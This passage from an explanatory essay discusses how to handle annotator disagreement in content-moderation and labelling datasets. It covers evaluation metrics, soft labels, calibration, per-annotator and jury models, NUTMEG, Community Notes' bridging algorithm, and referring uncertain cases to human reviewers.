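The Manhattan distance can also reward a model for hiding a minority. With two labels, it is twice the absolute error in the predicted share, so predicting the median share gives the best average score. Suppose 10% of people would call a certain kind of post ironic and five annotators label each one. In 59% of cases, none of the five will call it ironic, so the median is 0% and a model scores best by predicting that. Cross-entropy would reward the true figure of 10%, which is a good reason to report both measures.

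### Whose labels does the model get wrong?

An average over all labels can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose one-tenth of the labels come from members of the group that the comments attack. A model that matches 50% of those labels and 90% of the others still has an overall accuracy of 86%. Testers should report the results for each group separately, but a group's average can also hide disagreement among its members.

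They can also calculate a score for each annotator and average those scores, which *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) recommends so that the most prolific annotators don't dominate the result. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individuals' ratings on 46 datasets. The methods made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others, but not detectably larger errors for people who had supplied fewer labels. Some of the people who often disagreed may have been careless, and careless answers are hard for any method to predict.

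Even scoring a model on each annotator separately can miss whether it reproduces who agrees with whom. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much each pair of annotators agrees, first from their real labels and then from the predicted ones, and measure how far the two sets of results differ. In a test on judgements of how safe streets looked, one model was slightly less accurate than another (46% against 47%) but reproduced the pattern of agreement better, with an error of 0.29 instead of 0.36.

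A team can't do any of this if it has thrown away the individual labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) had to exclude two of its four datasets because they didn't record who gave which label. In the other two, the ranking of six models stayed stable when the annotators changed, even though groups of annotators often disagreed about individual items. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

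### Is the spread too narrow?

A quick test for compression is to divide the variance of a model's predictions by the variance of human labels. The model-generated essay scores Rangel and Davalos collected had 0.62 times the standard deviation of human scores, which is a variance ratio of 0.38. A low ratio may only mean that the model lacks information, as the law of total variance implies. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove the predictions are good either, because adding random noise also raises the ratio.

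Testers should also check whether the model predicts disagreement on the right items. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* measures the disagreement on an item as one minus the share of its most common label, so the comment with a 60–40 vote scores 0.4. It correlates the predicted disagreement with the real disagreement across items. This measure can't detect a model that swaps the majority and minority, because a 40–60 vote also scores 0.4.

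### How many annotators does each item need?

A soft label from only a few annotators is a poor estimate of what people think. If the population splits 60–40 on a question, we can calculate how far the observed share will typically be from 60%, and what Manhattan distance a model would get if it predicted the true split exactly.

| Annotators per item | Typical error in the share | Average distance for a perfect prediction |
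|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 0.33 |
| 10 | 15 points | 0.24 |
| 40 | 8 points | 0.12 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.08 |

The winning score of 0.42 for irony, with about five annotators per item, may therefore be closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

Estimating an item's variance also takes many labels. The three datasets in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) have roughly four, five and eleven labels per item. If ratings followed a bell curve, the estimate for a single item would typically be off by about 80% with four labels and 45% with eleven. Averaging over many items reduces this error, so a team can estimate the overall ratio with fewer labels per item.

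Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated two models, one that labelled as people do and one with 30% of its answers changed at random. They calculated how many human labels a test needs to tell the two apart. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, comparing label distributions required 1,000 labels and worked best with 100 per conversation, the most they tried. Measuring accuracy against the majority label required 5,000 labels and worked best with 40 per conversation. On a set of social media comments, accuracy worked best with one label per comment, and comparing distributions worked best with 20.

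Other work favours collecting fewer labels per item and covering more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that each additional label on the same item helped less, and that spreading a fixed number of labels over more items did better at all 15 budgets it tested. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test for language models used as judges, uses three labels per item and recommends at least 100 items, though it notes that larger panels may matter where people often disagree.

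These recommendations differ partly because the tests have different aims. Three to five labels per item are usually enough for comparing accuracy, and a team looking for rare failures should spend most of its budget on more items. To measure how opinions split on each item, the team should collect about 40 or more labels per item for a smaller sample. That sample can't replace the larger test. At 100 labels per conversation, 1,000 labels cover only ten conversations, and the chance that any of the ten includes a problem found in 1% of conversations is about 10%.

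## What can replace the average?

The main alternatives to averaging differ in how much they need to know about the annotators. Some need only the number of votes for each label, while others need to know who cast them or which groups those people belong to. (Adjudication, the surprisingly popular rule and reward models that predict a range of scores are alternatives too, for the narrower problems described earlier.)

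### Keeping the split

Soft labels need the least information. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, training on them also made models better at showing which items people dispute. The correlation between a model's uncertainty about an item and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on sentence inference, and from 0.35 to 0.49 on ambiguous photographs. The main drawback is that each item needs several labels, though an average of 6.7 was enough to improve predictions about politeness. Soft labels suit ambiguous items and matters of taste, where the user needs to know how opinions are split, but they preserve careless labels as well as sincere ones.

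A team may get most of the benefit without retraining its model. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied Instagram comments that five crowdworkers each labelled as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The study used 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common level of severity. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments.

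The researchers scored 11 models against the majority labels, and the best five were nearly tied, with F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70, averaged over the three levels of severity. They then adjusted the probabilities of a model trained on majority labels. The simplest adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one number. With two categories, this divides the log-odds by that number. If a model gives a comment a 95% chance of being severe, the log-odds are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by 2 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. A fuller adjustment, with 12 numbers, can also correct a model that assigns too much probability to one level.

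The table below uses the Brier score, which here adds up the squared differences between the predicted probability of each label and the share of annotators who chose it. The best achievable score was about 0.069 rather than 0, because five votes are only a small sample of opinion.

| Version of the model | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
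| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a fuller adjustment, using majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a fuller adjustment, using the annotators' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on the splits, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

Most of the gain came from reducing an overconfident model's confidence. The fuller adjustment worked as well with one label per comment as with five, because it estimates its 12 numbers from the whole dataset. A platform could therefore use it on labels it already has, though it would need several labels per comment to check the result.

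These findings only partly carried over to two other datasets. On irony, temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement, and retraining raised that to 67%. On abuse in conversations with chatbots, the figures were 27% and 32%. Calibration again provided most of the gain, but no method closed more than a third of the gap. The fuller adjustment did no better than temperature scaling on either dataset.

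Retraining on the splits also gave no clear benefit on the 487 severe comments, which probably matter most to a moderator. A single distribution also can't show who disagrees. In the irony data, the majority of men and the majority of women gave different answers on 26% of items. Retraining brought the predictions closer to both groups' labels than calibration alone did, but they still fitted women's labels worse than men's, and the gap was almost unchanged.

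### One output per annotator

To predict who will disagree, a model needs to know who gave each label. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a language model with a shared part that reads the text and a separate output for each annotator. Training on each post adjusts the shared part and the outputs for the annotators who labelled it. Given a new post, the model predicts every annotator's label, and a team can combine these predictions by vote or some other rule.

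If three of 18 annotators label each post, two nearly identical posts can get opposite majority labels because different people judged them. A model with a separate output for each annotator removes this source of inconsistency by taking the majority of all 18 predicted labels for every post.

On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, the F1 score for detecting hate speech rose from 57.3 with majority labels to 59.5 with separate outputs, and training took only about two minutes longer. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but sensitivity fell from 69% to 60%. A platform that worries most about missed hate speech might prefer the majority-label model, or require fewer than half of the predicted votes to flag a post.

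Using a separate output for each annotator works poorly when annotators have labelled very few items. In an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, some had no positive examples for an emotion, and separate outputs beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. The method suits a small panel whose members each label many items and differ in consistent ways.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, reduce this problem by pooling annotators who tend to agree:

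1. Measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have labelled, allowing for chance.
2. Sort the annotators into a few groups, usually three, so that people who agree are together.
3. Take the majority label within each group.
4. Train a shared model with one output per group instead of one per annotator.

Researchers collected 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. On 15 of them, they compared predicting one output per group of annotators with predicting one output per annotator. Grouping did better on 11 of the 15, and did better than majority labels on all 15.

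Some of those victories mean little because the majority-label models had probably failed to train. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, they scored 23.5 and 26.5, almost exactly what a model would score by giving every post the most common label. The researchers also scored every method against the majority label, which can't show whether a minority's view survived. Grouping needs no personal information, but a few dissenters may end up in a larger group that outvotes them.

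### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the user decide whose predicted votes count. As Belay and colleagues describe it, the method models each annotator using details such as gender, race, education, politics and religion. It then combines the predictions for a jury drawn from the groups the user wants represented.

Suppose, as before, that everyone in the group attacked by a comment finds it hateful, and so do 30% of other people. A jury of five decides by majority, and the user chooses how many jurors come from the group.

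| Seats for the group | Chance that the jury finds the comment hateful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 100% |

In jury learning, the number of seats each group gets largely decides the outcome, so the method suits disagreements about values only if somebody is willing to defend the choice of jury.

It also requires personal information that many datasets lack. The jurors' judgements are only predictions and can be wrong, as can those of the similar model that Fleisig and colleagues built. A team could therefore include three members of a group on the jury and still misrepresent what they think.

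### Careless labels and real differences

The methods so far treat careless answers much like sincere disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to separate the two by assuming that each item has one true label for each group of annotators. It also assumes that an annotator either gives their group's label or answers carelessly, and that some people are careless more often than others. The method estimates the groups' labels and each person's carelessness together, much as Dawid–Skene does with a single true label per item. If men and women consistently give different answers, the method keeps both, but it gives less weight to anyone who often departs from their own group's answer.

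The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, while methods that assume a single truth did worse for the minority the more the groups disagreed. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older single-truth method. A team that relies on a single-truth method might dismiss careful people because they belong to a minority.

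Small groups need far more labels. In another simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the annotators, but a group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15. With 15 randomly chosen annotators per item, 0.9¹⁵ = 21% of the items would have no one from the smaller group, so recruiting its members directly is probably cheaper.

On real ratings of politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted new annotators' views better than models trained on majority labels or on every individual label. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. One likely reason is that people within the same group disagreed, while NUTMEG assumes they agree. It therefore treats a woman who sincerely disagrees with most other women as careless. NUTMEG suits tasks where the groups are known and the members of each mostly agree.

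### Agreement between opposed groups

Another approach is to look for answers accepted by people who usually disagree. Researchers call this bridging, and the largest test of it is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful.

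Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the original method, named after the feature's first name. For rater *u* and note *n*,

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's generosity. The number fᵤ places the rater on a line between two opposing viewpoints, and fₙ measures how much the note appeals to one side. The term iₙ is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it has to reach 0.40 before the note appears. The model estimates the viewpoints from which raters tend to agree with each other, without any data on their politics.

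Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each *i* and 0.03 times the square of each *f*. The heavier penalty makes the model explain ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose the model would otherwise expect a rating of 0.5, and raters on the two sides have viewpoints of 1 and −1. If many people on the first side rate a note as helpful and nobody on the other side rates it, the model has to explain an extra 0.5:

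iₙ + fₙ ≈ 0.5

The penalty is smallest when 0.15iₙ = 0.03fₙ, so fₙ is five times iₙ. That makes iₙ about 0.08, and the note stays hidden. If both sides find the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, because raising the prediction for one side would lower it for the other. Then iₙ is about 0.5 and the note appears, even though the average rating would be 1 in both cases.

In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with an older rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the older rule. Because the researchers used that survey to choose between methods, the 41% figure may overstate bridging's effect. In a second survey, the reduction for bridging was 26%. In separate experiments on Twitter, people who saw notes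 were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post.

Later research also suggests that the notes X publishes are mostly good. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and others in which notes reduced resharing by 45% to 62%.

### Why correct notes stay hidden

X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Meta, which adopted a version of the system, published 6%. Many of the unpublished notes presumably deserved to stay hidden, but not all. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election. It also cites research showing that accurate notes are less likely to appear when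 the subject is more polarising.

Bridging rewards agreement between opposed groups rather than accuracy. If one side rejects a true correction, the model attributes the other side's support to its viewpoint. *Bridging Systems* (2023) warns that bridging may be too neutral a goal where the quality of information matters much more than mutual understanding.

Notes also need many ratings. In Laprevotte's account of the current formula, a note's score is

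average surplus × k / (k + 8.97)

where *k* is the number of ratings and the surplus is how far each rating exceeds what the rater's generosity and viewpoint predict. A note with an average surplus of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte reconstructed the scoring and found 529,847 notes that failed only on this score. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had, but many received no more. A favourable rating can even count against a note. If a note is just above the threshold, a new rating with a surplus of 0.2 can pull it below.

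The model may also recognise too few kinds of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension besides left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of those far from neutral may have been less helpful. But if people with the same politics find a note helpful whether or not they trust public health agencies, the current model has no way to record that agreement.

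Since September 2022, raters have had to match the system's eventual verdicts to earn the right to write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. The new rule may not explain the whole change, because Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, though established raters shifted more than new ones. If people rate a note by guessing the verdict, their ratings are no longer independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence.

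Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as broad and strong as that of several notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger than theirs. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 75% of the notes that X did and 35,945 others. A broader sample of raters judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's rule published.

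Bridging suits disputes between opposed camps when publishing a bad note would do more harm than publishing nothing. It is a poor way to find a fact that one camp denies or that only a few specialists know.

### Passing a case to a person

A model can also decline to decide and refer the case to someone else. This adds a third option to the earlier rule for deciding whether to flag a scan. Let *R* be the cost of a referral, including delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. If *p* is now the chance that a comment is harmful, and *M* and *F* are still the costs of a miss and a false alarm, referring is cheapest when *R* is below both *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*:

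R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If the platform assigns a loss of 9 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.3 to a referral, it should refer comments with a chance of harm between 3.3% and 70%, leave up those below that range and remove those above it. If the loss from a referral is 0.9 or more, it should never refer anything.

The rule works only if *p* is right for the kind of comment in question. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 comments a 2% chance of being harmful, and 20 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated on these comments, but all 20 could contain the same coded insult, which it doesn't recognise. The rule would refer none of those 20. If most annotators missed the insult too, the training labels would be "harmless", and the team's usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

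Bisharat and colleagues found that their models' uncertainty was barely better than guessing at identifying comments on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed (ROC AUC 0.54, against 0.5 for guessing), even though the models made errors on these comments 1.9 times as often as on clearer ones. Calibration hardly helped, and temperature scaling can't help when there are only two categories, because it doesn't change the order of comments from most to least certain. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had more success with a model that had separate outputs. Disagreement among those outputs tracked the annotators' disagreement better than an ordinary model's confidence did, but the model still made some errors when its outputs almost all agreed.

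Knowing where people disagree may not improve referrals much either. When Bisharat and colleagues referred the 30% of comments the model was least confident about, it was right on 77.0% of the rest. Using the annotators' actual disagreement to help choose the comments raised this only to 77.2%. They therefore recommend using confidence to choose which comments to refer, and showing moderators the predicted split. They didn't test whether seeing the split improves moderators' decisions. Their accuracy figures also count the majority label as correct, so the test can't show whether referral catches comments that the majority got wrong.

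A team should refer some cases to a human reviewer regardless of the model's confidence, such as a random sample and any comment that a member of the targeted group reports. The reviewer must also know something the annotators didn't. Asking another person who has never seen a coded insult to label it just adds one more wrong vote. Munir (2026), in *Reclaiming the Loop*, proposes assigning items to annotators whose background fits the content, and using their reasons as well as their labels when combining judgements.

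### One decision for everyone

A practical objection to all of these methods is that a platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up. If a method predicts that 60% of people find the comment harmless and 40% find it severe, the platform still has to choose a rule for turning that prediction into a decision.

A better prediction may hardly change the action taken. In the cyberbullying study, the calibrated majority-label model and the calibrated model trained on how annotators' labels split chose different severity levels for 19% of comments. But they disagreed for only 2% about whether the comment was severe and would therefore be escalated.

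Postponing the choice is still useful because one prediction can serve several decisions. A platform might put a warning on a comment if 20% of people would find it severe, remove it at 50% and ban the writer only at 90%. A majority vote taken before training applies the same 50% rule to all three. If the model instead predicts the percentage, the platform can later change its removal threshold without collecting new labels or retraining.

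Some decisions don't have to be the same for everyone. Users could choose juries to filter what they see, for example, while the platform applies one rule on threats to everyone. But a filter doesn't protect someone from a comment that other people can still read and act on, so the platform would have to decide which harms to leave to users' settings.
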